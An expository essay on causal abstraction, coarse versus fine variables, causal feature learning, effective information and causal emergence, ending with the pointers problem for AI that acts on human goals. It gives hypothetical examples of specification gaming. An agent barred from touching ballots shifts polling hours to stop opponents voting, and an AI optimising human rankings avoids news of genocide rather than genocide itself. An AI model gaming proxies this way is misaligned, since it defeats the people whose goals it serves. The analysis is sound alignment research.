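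If the simplest action is the one with the fewest steps, "go left" means walking to the middle position on the left, which always gives −1, and "go right" means walking to the middle position on the right, which always gives +1. Following the model then leads to the wrong side. So the result of a test depends on a measure of simplicity that has to come from outside the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues add that the intervention map only moves the question down a level, because someone still has to determine which actions carry out the fine interventions, perhaps with an even finer model. They think this regress stops for artificial neural networks, where an intervention on a neuron is unambiguous, but that most applications have no such level.

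### Forbidding interventions that have no counterpart

Instead of testing new abilities, a designer could forbid the agent from using any that lack a counterpart in the coarse model. This would rule out setting ballot 3 in the count model but not in the result model, where the intervention's counterpart is doing nothing. The rule therefore works only with a strong abstraction.

Even then, the rule separates good actions from bad ones poorly. If a machine misreads voter 3's ballot, the rule forbids correcting the error, because that means setting one ballot, but it allows replacing all three ballots.

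A designer could add more prohibitions, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that the agent's new best plan may be the permitted plan most similar to the one just prohibited. For example, an agent forbidden to touch the ballots might change polling hours so that likely opponents can't vote.

Sometimes the designer would even have to forbid doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern give an abstract example that we can picture as two rooms, each lit if its own lamp or a shared floodlight outside is on. The coarse model records only whether each room is lit. Turning off the floodlight still leaves every combination of lit and dark rooms possible, so its counterpart in the coarse model is to do nothing. But if each of the three lights is independently on half the time, turning off the floodlight raises the chance that both rooms are dark from 1/8 to 1/4. Beckers and Halpern restore the abstraction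 by allowing only interventions that include turning off the floodlight. This rules out leaving everything alone, because the floodlight might be on.

### Variables that survive new abilities

The remaining option is to state goals in variables that stay reliable as abilities change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) suggests looking for the coarsest description whose interventions people can carry out, whose background conditions are stable, and whose predictions hold across many realizations. It treats any choice of level as a conjecture, because a change at the fine level can break a condition the coarse description depends on. Research on natural latents, summaries that different agents could translate into one another's models, pursues a related idea.

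Allowing more interventions can only add requirements, so variables that work for a large set of interventions also work for the smaller sets within it. But those variables may not be very coarse. Suppose the campaign replaces the count with two variables, ballot 3 and the number of votes in favor among the other two people. The new model correctly predicts the effect of setting ballot 3, but none of its interventions corresponds to setting ballot 1. To cover each ballot separately, the model needs all three ballots, which makes it the fine model again.

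Variables that give reliable predictions may still not capture what people value. The campaign might add a variable F that is 1 if every voter marked their own ballot, and value a pass at 10 only when F is 1. This goal gives the right answer however many ballots the agent learns to set. But if the agent learns to deceive voter 3 into voting yes, F is still 1, and the campaign has to decide whether it would call that vote free.

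## Learning coarse variables from fine-grained data

In every example so far, a modeler chose the coarse variables, such as a vote count or the sum of LDL and HDL, and then used the definitions of abstraction to check whether the choice worked. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online essay, points out that most uses of causal models start from variables that already correspond to familiar things, which hides much of the work. Someone who has only fine-grained data, such as the pixels of an image, must first construct the variables. An agent that has adopted a finer model must do the same if it has no map back to its old one.

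### Grouping causes and effects

Causal feature learning constructs coarse variables from fine-grained data. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) starts from a chosen outcome, such as whether a person or an animal shows some behavior after seeing an image. It puts two images in the same group if showing either one gives the behavior the same probability. The coarse cause is the variable whose value is the image's group.

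In Xia and Bareinboim's version of the cholesterol example, this rule puts the combination of high LDL and low HDL (a risk of 0.9) in one group and the other three combinations (a risk of 0.1 each) in another. With Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, the four combinations have four different risks, so the rule merges none of them. It doesn't produce total cholesterol in either case. A variable built this way can't have an ambiguous effect on the chosen outcome, because every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect.

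Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extend the method to cases in which nobody has chosen the outcome in advance. Let i stand for a fine state of the cause and j for a fine state of the effect. Their rules are

i₁ and i₂ belong together if P(j | do(i₁)) = P(j | do(i₂)) for every j,

j₁ and j₂ belong together if P(j₁ | do(i)) = P(j₂ | do(i)) for every i.

They prove that these groups are the coarsest ones from which it is possible to recover the effect of every fine intervention.

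One test of the algorithm used simulated recordings from 100 neurons. Each of 10,000 images contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. In half of the neurons, a horizontal bar produced a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produced a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images but showed their own rhythm half the time. The algorithm estimated how likely each recording was after each image, then grouped the images and the recordings by these estimates. It found the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Grouping the recordings by how similar they looked would have split each kind of response in two, according to whether the unresponsive neurons were showing their rhythm.

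Someone who cares only about the pulse can use a still coarser pair of variables, "contains a horizontal bar" and "pulse". "Contains a vertical bar" is not a cause of the pulse. Setting it does not determine whether there is also a horizontal bar, so the probability of a pulse could be 0 or 0.8. Chalupka and colleagues state without proof that almost no systems have such coarser pairs. They consider it strong evidence of separate mechanisms when such pairs act independently of each other, as the two kinds of bar do here. They acknowledge that the original groups may be hardly coarser than the fine states, as in Spirtes and Scheines's example.

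### Using records to save experiments

Because the rules refer to interventions, applying them directly would take an experiment for every fine state. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰. Observational data are easier to collect, but they mix causes with correlations. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, a horizontal bar in an image causes a behavior, while a hidden factor both produces a vertical bar in the image and makes the behavior more likely. Both bars predict the behavior, but adding a vertical bar to an image would not change the behavior.

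Suppose we group the images by P(t | i), the probability of the behavior in the records given the image, instead of by P(t | do(i)). If P(t | i) differs for each of the four combinations of bars, we get four observed groups. Grouping by effects gives only two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one, and each is a union of observed groups.

By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, members of the same observed group almost always have the same effects. Among the probability distributions that produce a given set of observed groups, the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a distribution picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being an exception. A researcher can therefore run one experiment for each observed group, four in this example, and merge the groups whose results agree. The 2015 paper proves the same for groups of effects.

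Chalupka and colleagues show that there are exceptions, in which inputs with the same observed success rate have different causal effects. Suppose a campaign has two versions of its advertisement. Version A passes the proposal in 60% of friendly towns and 20% of hostile ones, while version B passes it in 80% and 40%, so B is better by 20 points in both kinds of town. But if 75% of the towns that saw A were friendly, compared with 25% of those that saw B, the records show a 50% success rate for both. A researcher who grouped versions by their recorded success rates would put A and B together and test only one of them. A campaign that values a pass at 10 units of utility could then lose 2 units of expected utility by choosing A instead of B.

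The exception requires the numbers to cancel exactly. If 76% of the towns that saw A were friendly, its success rate would be 50.4%, and the theorem's guarantee would hold again, but it takes about 250,000 records of each version to distinguish 50.4% from 50% reliably. Exact cancellation also need not be a coincidence, because a manager who moved the two versions between towns until their success rates matched would always produce it. Kinney and Watson (2020) note in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that such results matter only if one accepts the underlying measure as a guide to which distributions are likely.

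### El Niño without labels

In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues applied the method to the Pacific data that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern later used as their main example. The data consist of 13,140 weekly averages of wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a 9-by-55 grid. The algorithm had no information about when El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña, had occurred.

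The method sorted the winds and the temperatures into four patterns each. Westerly winds along the equator went with the warm water of El Niño, and easterly winds north of the equator went with the cold water of La Niña. Easterly winds along the equator went with slightly colder water, and those south of it with slightly warmer water. Neither grouping the temperature maps by similarity nor grouping combined maps of wind and temperature found El Niño. The method did because it compared the temperatures that followed different winds.

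Researchers cannot control the wind over the Pacific, so they cannot run the experiments needed to identify the causal groups from these observed ones. If the theorem's guarantee holds, the causal groups are unions of the four wind patterns, but researchers cannot tell from the records which patterns to merge.

### Grouping by utility

Causal feature learning, like effective information, uses only probabilities. Kinney and Watson object that the right way to group values also depends on what an agent wants. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke and, if so, which brand. The table gives the probability of dying at each age, with the utility of that outcome in parentheses.

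| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947.05 |
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729.32 |

For someone who doesn't smoke, the expected utility is −1 + 50 + 1,896 + 2.05 = 1,947.05.

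Causal feature learning keeps the two brands separate because their probabilities differ by a few thousandths. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later because the two outcomes are equally likely in every row. Kinney and Watson regard both results as mistakes.

Merging the two age outcomes does not change any expected utility as long as the person has only these three options. The two outcomes are always equally likely, so we can give the merged outcome the average of their utilities. For Marlboro smokers, the average is 600 and the merged outcome has probability 0.052, which contributes 31.2, the same as the two outcomes contribute separately. Merging becomes harmful when there is a new option, such as a treatment that lets Marlboro smokers who would have died before 50 live past 90 instead. The treatment is worth 0.026 × 3,100 = 80.6 to a Marlboro smoker, but the merged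 outcome still has probability 0.052, so the coarse model shows no gain.

Kinney and Watson's replacement, pragmatic causal feature learning, groups outcomes and actions using the agent's utility function. It merges two outcomes only if they have the same utility whichever action led to them, so all four age ranges stay separate. It puts the actions with the highest expected utility in one group and all the others in a second. Here the action groups are "no smoking" and "smoking", as most people would expect.

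But the second group contains every action except the best one. If the person could no longer choose not to smoke, perhaps because of a bad addiction, the grouped model could not rank the brands, although Marlboro is better by 42.68. A fourth option that killed everyone before age 50, with an expected utility of about −1,000, would join the two brands in the same group. It would be safer to merge only actions whose expected utilities lie within some tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 50, the brands would still merge, the fatal option would stay separate, and an agent whose best option became unavailable would lose at most 50 in expected utility by choosing arbitrarily within a group.

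The method also needs a utility for every combination of action and outcome as input. Kinney and Watson consider the objection that this makes discovery trivial, because the algorithm only returns the interests of whoever supplied the utilities. They answer that scientific discovery always depends on goals. That may be a fair description of science, but it doesn't help someone who knows only a coarse goal and wants to translate it to a finer model, because the method requires the fine utility function that this person is trying to find.

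Their second analysis of the Pacific data shows how strongly the groups depend on the utility function. They assumed an agent that wants the sea to be at 26°C, with a utility of about 3 at that temperature and about −1 at temperatures more than 0.3 degrees away. With this utility function, the only wind pattern that stood out was an extreme version of the westerly wind behind El Niño. The wind that goes with La Niña no longer had its own group.

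### Learning a model over chosen variables

Researchers often already have some idea of the coarse variables and need to learn the causal model that connects them. For this case, *Neural Causal Abstractions* gives an algorithm that requires data on the fine variables, a grouping of those variables and their values, and a causal graph over the groups. The algorithm trains two neural networks that follow this graph and reproduce the coarsened data, one to make the quantity of interest, such as the effect of a treatment, as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two values match, that value is correct. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with ideal training, the algorithm returns a value exactly when the graph and the data determine it.

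In one of their examples, a cancer drug comes in two doses and works only for rich patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. Of the patients who take both, 85% recover. If everyone took both, only 50% would. Suppose the coarse model contains only "completed treatment" and "recovered", with a graph that allows for a hidden common cause. Models that fit the data perfectly can give recovery rates under full treatment anywhere from 29% to 95%, so the algorithm fails. If the coarse model also includes wealth, the recovery rate under full treatment is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Even if a patient values only recovery, the model must include wealth to predict how full treatment affects it.

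The algorithm relies on the researcher to decide which values to merge. Xia and Bareinboim show the risk with an example about calories. Twenty grams of protein and twenty grams of carbohydrate each contain 80 calories, but if only protein affects body mass index, a model that records only calories will be wrong. They prove that, without more information about the fine-grained equations, the only grouping guaranteed to be safe keeps every value separate. For images, they therefore learn a new encoding that is easier to work with but keeps all the information, so it is not coarser.

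### Learning the map by optimal transport

Sometimes both models exist and only the map between their states is missing, as in de Blanc's corridor. To learn this map, the method of Felekis and colleagues needs the causal graphs of both models, the intervention map, and samples from each model under each intervention. It assumes no hidden common causes, but it does not need the models' equations.

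One method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of material into a new shape with the least work. For each pair of matched interventions, a transport plan moves the probability on fine states onto coarse states. Moving a fine state to a coarse one counts as less work the more matched interventions both states fit. For example, a fine state in which the person smokes fits "make the person smoke", so moving it to a coarse state that also fits this intervention counts as less work. Other terms in the objective penalize plans that violate the rules connecting a model's distributions under different interventions, and favor plans that spread probability widely. Averaging the plans gives a map from each fine state to a probability distribution over coarse states.

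Felekis and colleagues prove that the optimization problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They don't prove that the solution is the correct map, and they leave open the question of when the estimated map exists and is unique.

They tested the method on a simulated model in which smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer, paired with a coarse model that omits tar. On interventions left out of training, the average abstraction error was 0.010. Solving for each intervention separately, without the causal penalties, gave 0.013, a difference well within the variation between runs. Replacing the intervention-based cost function with a standard one raised the error to 0.087. Most of the benefit therefore came from the intervention map, which the researcher must supply. In a version with only two interventions, the standard cost function did slightly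 better.

They also used the learned map to pool real battery manufacturing data from two laboratories, one of which had recorded its output in much more detail. When they predicted results for the laboratory with less detailed records, at a machine setting left out of training, the mean squared error was 1.40 with that laboratory's data alone and 0.19 with the pooled data. An earlier method that requires complete causal models had errors of 1.86 and 0.22. Since the two methods' errors differ even without pooling, the small gap on the pooled task is weak evidence about which map is better. On another pooled task, the two methods had errors of 0.80 and 1.22, but both varied widely between runs.

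A map can match every distribution and still pair the wrong states. Suppose the only interventions set whether a person smokes, and 20% of smokers get cancer. The cost of moving a state then depends only on smoking. A map could send every smoker, sick or healthy, to "cancer" with probability 0.2 and to "healthy" with probability 0.8. This map reproduces all the distributions, costs no more than the correct map and spreads probability more widely, so the method will select it.

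If health is worth 1 and cancer 0, carrying these values through the map gives a sick smoker and a healthy smoker the same value of 0.8. This is good enough for deciding whether to smoke, but an agent that used it to decide whether to cure a smoker's cancer would conclude that the cure was worth nothing.

### Recovering causal variables from raw observations

Causal representation learning aims to recover causal variables, such as the positions of objects, from raw data such as camera images. These variables are unknown functions of the pixels, which causes a problem for causal graphs. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that one graph generally cannot represent all the independences among fine variables and the coarse variables computed from them.

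In the vote example, suppose next year's donations to the campaign depend on the number of votes in favor, plus chance. Once we know the count, the individual ballots give no further information about donations, and once we know the ballots, the count adds nothing because we can calculate it from them. Some algorithms for learning causal graphs remove the link between two variables whenever the two are independent given other variables. Here they would remove the links from both the ballots and the count to donations, and conclude that the vote has no effect on donations. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a set of independent background factors and treat every variable, fine or coarse, as a function of them, so their definition of independence applies to both kinds in the same way.

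Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, ask what an agent could recover from raw observations to build a causal world model, which it would use to predict the effects of its actions and plan. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. In their example, a robot that sees only images must infer the objects, their attributes and relations, and how its actions change them in order to push a red block into a goal region. Existing theorems guarantee recovery of these parts only up to some ambiguity, and each theorem relies on its own assumptions.

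| Part of the model | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Mixing, rescaling and shifting of its variables; under stronger assumptions, only their order, scale and starting point |
| Objects | The order in which the model lists them |
| Causal graph | The choice among graphs that imply the same independences |
| Effects of actions | Whether a prediction is causal, unless actions are random or nothing unmeasured affects both action and outcome |

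Two models may list the red and blue blocks in opposite orders and make identical predictions. A robot whose goal is "put object 1 in the goal region" will push the red block under one model and the blue block under the other. Changes of scale can cause similar errors. If a hidden variable measures temperature with its sign reversed, an agent told to keep it high will make the room cold.

Kori and Russo therefore treat utility as a separate component that must change along with the rest. If T translates the states of one model into those of the other, the new utility function must satisfy

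Ũ(a, T(s)) = U(a, s)

for every action a and state s. When the predicted effects of actions also match under T, corresponding policies have the same expected total utility in both models, and the best policies correspond. Comparing predictions cannot reveal that somebody forgot to translate the goal. If the two blocks behave alike, it can't determine T either, so somebody has to point out which object is the red block.

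### Same effects, different value

Causal feature learning groups states only by their effects on the variables researchers record, even with unlimited data and perfect experiments. Suppose two anesthetics both keep patients still and leave them with no memory of the operation, but patients feel pain under one of them. If researchers record only movement, memory and recovery, the method will group the two drugs together, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for doing so. Recording signs of pain during the operation would separate the drugs, but researchers would record those signs only if they thought pain mattered.

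Variables that are finer than a person's values do less harm than variables that are coarser. Someone who doesn't care which brand of cigarette a smoker buys can give both brands the same utility, but no utility function over a merged variable can distinguish the two drugs. So it is safer to run the method with a long list of outcomes and let people merge the groups they value equally.

Researchers could also use people's judgments as the outcome. Chalupka and colleagues start from a behavior, which can be any response to an image, including a person's rating of it. If researchers showed people descriptions of fine states and grouped the descriptions by the ratings they caused, the groups would be based on value without needing a utility function in advance. But the ratings would depend on what the descriptions made visible. Someone who objects to forgery would rate a forged ballot that looks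 genuine the same as a real one unless the description mentioned the forgery.

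## Causal emergence and whether coarse causes are real

Even if a coarse model passes every test of abstraction, one can still doubt that its variables are real causes. If the ballots determine everything that happens after a vote, perhaps "the proposal passed" is only a convenient way to talk about ballots, and the passing itself causes nothing. A campaign that values a pass, or a person who values a friend's happiness, would then value something that has no effects.

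### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this doubt its best-known form in books such as *Mind in a Physical World*. He asked how a desire can move someone's arm if the state of their brain is already enough to move it. The same question applies to the vote. Suppose the proposal is to build a road, the votes are 110, and the town builds the road. The argument then has five premises.

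1. Dependence: the result cannot differ unless the ballots differ.
2. Distinctness: passing is not the same thing as the pattern 110, because 101 would also have been a pass.
3. Closure: the ballots were enough to bring about the road. (In Kim's version, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.)
4. Exclusion: an event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare cases such as two snipers hitting the same target at once.
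5. No coincidence: the ballots and the pass are not like the two snipers.

It follows that the ballots caused the road and the pass did not. The same argument seems to apply to the ballots, which consist of paper and ink, which consist of particles. As the neuroscientist Erik Hoel notes in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), all causal power would "drain away" to the lowest level, and every science except microphysics would study things that cause nothing.

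Kim himself gave up distinctness for many properties. If a property is defined by the job it does, then each instance of it is whatever does that job on that occasion. For example, a particular vote's passing is a particular pattern of ballots, so the two cannot compete as causes. He thought this account covered beliefs and desires but not the felt quality of experiences such as pain.

Other philosophers reject exclusion. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, observes that many large-scale things appear both to depend on their small-scale parts and to have effects of their own. On one of the two accounts she defends, a coarse feature has some of the powers of the fine-grained state that realizes it, and no new ones. The pass and the pattern 110 both have the power to get the road built, but the pattern also has the power to reveal that voter 3 voted against. Since the pass's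 powers are among the pattern's, the two do not compete.

### Causes at the right level of detail

Stephen Yablo replies to Kim that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than necessary. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The object's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. By this standard, the pass is a better candidate for the cause of the road than the pattern 110 is. Hoel gives a similar example in which a thermostat reads 20°C. Countless other arrangements of the particles in the room would have produced the same reading, but a different temperature would not have.

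Christian List and Peter Menzies state the idea in terms of difference-making. Roughly, a cause makes a difference if the effect would occur with it and would not occur without it. Without a pass, the town would not have built the road. But if the pattern had not been 110, it might have been 111, and the town would still have built the road. So the pass makes the difference rather than the exact pattern, and in this case the coarse cause excludes the fine one. This reply works only if the effect would be the same under the other realizations that might easily have occurred. Total cholesterol fails that condition, so the coarse variables the reply supports are much the same as those that pass the tests of abstraction.

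A follower of Kim can answer that proportionality identifies which fact best explains the road, but that the ballots alone produced it. The disagreement is then about what a cause is. James Woodward's interventionism gives a practical definition, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The definitions of causal abstraction use the same idea. Critics object that nobody can change the result without changing ballots, so every intervention on the result is "fat-handed", meaning that it also changes other causes of the road. Woodward responds that an intervention on a coarse variable need not hold that variable's realization fixed, because the realization is not a separate route to the effect.

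Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that interventionism supports causal explanations at the coarse level but denies that it shows any new causal power there. The weaker conclusion is enough for someone with a goal, such as the campaign, which has to choose between interventions and needs to know what would follow from each.

### Effective information

Hoel and his colleagues have tried to show that coarse causes can be stronger than fine ones by measuring them. Their original measure is effective information. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its n states with equal probability and sees how much each setting changes what happens next. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel writes it as

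EI = (1/n) Σ D(effects of setting state i ‖ average effects), summing over the n states,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The measure is zero if every setting has the same effects, and reaches its maximum of log₂ n if every setting leads with certainty to its own separate outcome. A switch that reliably controls a light has 1 bit, and a dial with 256 distinguishable settings has 8. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse model has more effective information than the fine model beneath it.

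Hoel's simplest example has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves at random to one of those three states. From state 4, it stays where it is. If someone sets all four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four. Setting state 1, 2 or 3 changes the probabilities of three outcomes from 1/4 to 1/3, which counts for log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Setting state 4 makes one outcome certain, which counts for log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The average is

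(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and calling the fourth state B, gives a coarse model in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. This model has 1 bit of effective information, more than the fine model has. As the random group gains states, the fine model's effective information falls toward zero while the coarse model's stays at 1 bit.

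Hoel compares merging to an error-correcting code. A sender transmits a message by setting the state, and a receiver reads the next one. If each of the four states is a symbol, a 12-bit message takes six steps, but the receiver can't tell the first three symbols apart and will probably make mistakes. Using only A and B as symbols takes twelve steps, but the message arrives without errors.

### The choice of weights

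Setting the system to A means putting it in state 1, 2 or 3. Researchers usually divide the interventions equally among the coarse states and then equally among the fine states within each, a rule that *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives in full. In this example, states 1, 2 and 3 each get a weight of 1/6 and state 4 gets 1/2. If we also use these weights in the four-state model, setting state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each of three outcomes from 1/6 to 1/3, and setting state 4 raises the probability of one outcome from 1/2 to 1. Each doubling counts as 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit.

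| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four-state model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the same weights, the two models have the same information. The gain appears only if we compare the four-state model in the first row with the merged model in the second.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this criticism in a blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, where he called the gain a "normalization issue". If the weights on the coarse states come from the weights on the fine ones, the fine state always carries at least as much information about the future as the coarse state, because the fine state determines the coarse one. Aaronson accepts that there are causes at higher levels. His example is that he scratched his nose because it itched, which he sees as compatible with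 the nose being made of particles.

Hoel does not dispute the arithmetic. His 2016 paper says that a coarse model "warps" the distribution of interventions and that the gain comes from this. He defends the practice in *a primer on causal emergence*, a reply to Aaronson on Hoel's site, The Intrinsic Perspective. An experimenter who wants to know whether a switch controls a bulb flips it up half the time and down half the time. If every arrangement of the switch's atoms had to be equally likely instead, the measured strength of the switch would depend on how many arrangements count as "up". A perfect switch with twice as many arrangements for "up" as for "down" would score 0.92 bits instead of 1.

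This is a good reason to give each model its own equal weights when measuring it, but a weaker reason to think the fine model misses a cause. Someone who had only the four-state model could send messages with states 1 and 4, never use the other two, and get 1 bit per step without errors. Hoel would count this as a coarse model because it leaves states out, but the sender could find it without merging any states.

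The weights don't matter to an agent with a goal, since it chooses a single intervention. Setting a coarse state amounts to setting one of its fine states, so the best plan in the fine model is at least as good as the best plan in the coarse one, and may be better. For example, someone can get a one-third chance of the system being in state 1 at the next step by setting state 1, 2 or 3, a goal that can't be expressed in the merged model. Coarse models do help agents that have imprecise control, as in Chvykov and Hoel's dimmer switch example, or too little time to calculate.

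### What the averages hide

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's method can merge states with different effects. Setting the merged variable is then an ambiguous manipulation, and averaging over its realizations hides the ambiguity without resolving it. They also argue that coarsening a model and then looking several steps ahead should give the same result as looking ahead and then coarsening, but under Hoel's method the results can differ.

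One of the paper's referees doubted that the ambiguity was so serious, arguing that merging causes with opposite effects should lower effective information. The referee is right about total cholesterol. With Spirtes and Scheines's risks, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have 0.21 bits of effective information about heart disease, and the total has only 0.01, so choosing the variable with more effective information would rule out the total.

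Merging states with somewhat different effects can still raise effective information. Suppose a machine has three working modes and a fourth state in which it is broken for good. From any working mode it moves to mode 1 or mode 2 at random, except that from mode 3 it breaks down one time in ten. The four-state model has 0.73 bits of effective information, and merging the three modes into "working" raises this to 0.89. But the merged model gives a working machine a 1/30 chance of breaking down at each step, and therefore a 64% chance of breaking down within 30 steps. In fact, a machine that starts in mode 1 or 2 never breaks down, and one that starts in mode 3 can break down only at the first step. If the starting mode is equally likely to be any of the three, the chance of a breakdown within 30 steps is 3.3%.

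### The revised theory

Hoel's 2025 version replaces effective information with a score built from two quantities. Determinism is high when a cause makes its effect nearly certain, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. They generalize the ideas of a sufficient cause and a necessary one. The score is

determinism + specificity − 1,

which lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, it is effective information divided by log₂ n, its largest possible value.

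In the four-state example, the fine model scores 0.41 and the merged model scores 1. If we use the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 for both models, the fine model's score rises to 0.5 and the merged model's stays at 1. The merged model therefore still scores higher despite Aaronson's objection, as Hoel says it should. But both models now transmit 1 bit, so the gain comes from dividing by the number of bits the states could carry, which is 2 for the fine model and 1 for the merged model.

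Hoel also uses plain probabilities in place of the two generalized quantities, which show where the gain comes from. Setting state 1 gives only a one-third chance of state 2, while setting A makes A certain, so the merged model scores higher partly because its effects are easier to predict. Setting state 1 also makes it certain that the next state will be in A, but state 1 isn't necessary for this, because setting state 2 or 3 would have had the same effect. This is Yablo's point about the scarlet object, expressed in probabilities, and a follower of Kim can answer it the same way.

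The other change is that every scale now counts for what it adds. The original theory picked out only the scale with the most effective information, which could mean that the fine level did not count as a cause. In one of Hoel's examples, a system with eight states scores 0.66 at the fine level and 1 once he merges four states that behave identically. The fine level keeps its 0.66, and the coarser descriptions share the remaining 0.34. Hoel offers this as a gentler answer to the exclusion argument, since coarse causes add to fine ones instead of replacing them.

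Hoel's 2025 paper follows a single path from fine to coarse descriptions. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares all the ways of merging a system's states, of which there are 4,140 for eight states. In a five-state system, only five of the 52 possible descriptions add anything. Hoel's single-path version also discards any coarse description that mispredicts the system's next five steps, which would exclude the merged model of the machine. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because it made no significant difference to their results, though it would matter to the machine's owner.

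One limit of the original theory remains. If every fine state leads with certainty to its own unique successor, the fine level already has the highest possible score, so no coarse description can exceed it. Hoel replies that few scientific models are like this, and that a model of the whole universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene. But whether a pass or a desire counts as an emergent cause would still depend on how noisy the underlying physics is, or on where someone draws the system's boundary.

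### From real causes to values

Jansma and Hoel connect their theory to something people value. They propose that human freedom and autonomy require the psychological level to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body, and they want designers of brain implants to preserve this. A more general argument along these lines would protect all values over coarse variables:

1. Coarse variables are real causes.
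2. Real causes are fit objects of value.
3. So values over coarse variables survive the move to a finer model.

Whether coarse variables are real causes depends on the variable and on the test. In the interventionist sense, the pass is a cause of the road, but total cholesterol is not a well-defined cause of heart disease. Emergence is a different test with less settled results. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison of several measures of causation that found emergence with every measure. That supports the claim that the effect is common, but each comparison starts with a choice of what to merge and what to measure. Liu and Zhang (2026) build both choices into their definition in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*. They reduce polygons from 81 corners to 9 and compare two measures of symmetry. Both measures improve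 in one case, but in another case one improves and the other gets worse. They add that the best coarse description for a given purpose need not be unique or show emergence.

Being a real cause is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a fit object of value. A dial with 256 settings, wired to a bulb in a sealed and empty room, has 8 bits of effective information, but nobody has a reason to care about the dial or the bulb. Conversely, the sister wants only that voter 3 vote in favor, though his ballot has little effect on the result. Without the advertisement, the proposal has a 0.64 chance of passing if he votes yes and a 0.16 chance if he votes no, so his ballot has just 0.18 bits of effective information about the result. If the other two voters are both firm supporters, it has none. Her wish is the same in either case. People may even value features that have no distinctive effects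 at all.

The claim does hold for things people value as means. A patient who wants low total cholesterol only to protect her heart has a reason to drop the goal when she learns that the total has no stable effect. Things people want for their own sake matter as goals if an agent can bring them about. The valued variable has to be a predictable effect of the agent's interventions, but it need not cause anything further.

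Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The bribed pass scores as well as an honest one on any of these measures, but the campaign may still value it less. Causal strength concerns what a coarse state leads to, but a finer model can change a person's mind by showing how the state came about.

Jansma and Hoel's concern about autonomy has more force, because values that had no effect on conduct would be idle, but the interventionist test answers it. When a pass is worth 10 and an advertisement costs 1, the campaign runs the advertisement. If someone persuades the campaign that a pass is worth only 2, the expected utilities become 0.296 with the advertisement and 0.704 without, so it doesn't run the advertisement. Changing what the campaign values therefore changes what it does, whichever account of the neurons involved is right.

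Values over coarse variables don't depend on the argument. Even if Kim is right that only the ballots cause the road, the abstraction map and the pullback stay the same, so a campaign manager convinced by Kim would calculate the same expected utilities and still run the advertisement.

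## Treating a person's world model as an abstraction of an AI's

In the examples so far, the people who set a goal could also say how it depends on the fine variables. The campaign, for instance, knows what a ballot is and how many votes are needed to pass. An AI that acts for someone may not have this information. The person states the goal in terms of their own model of the world, the AI plans with a different and more accurate model, and perhaps nobody knows how the two correspond.

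### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes this difficulty in his essay *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as an ideal agent with a causal model and a utility function over its variables. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them without observing them. For example, people infer trees, cars and other people's moods from light and sound. They care about the latent variables themselves, not only about their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and merely believing it would not fulfill that hope.

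An AI can't avoid the problem by asking the person to rank outcomes. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, and a genocide is quietly taking place in one of them. The person doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as the others, but ranks worlds low when the news shows mass graves. The AI ends up avoiding news reports of genocide instead of genocide. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions fails too, because the person would have to predict the effects of those actions. A premodern thinker, for example, may not have been able to fit genetic engineering into their model.

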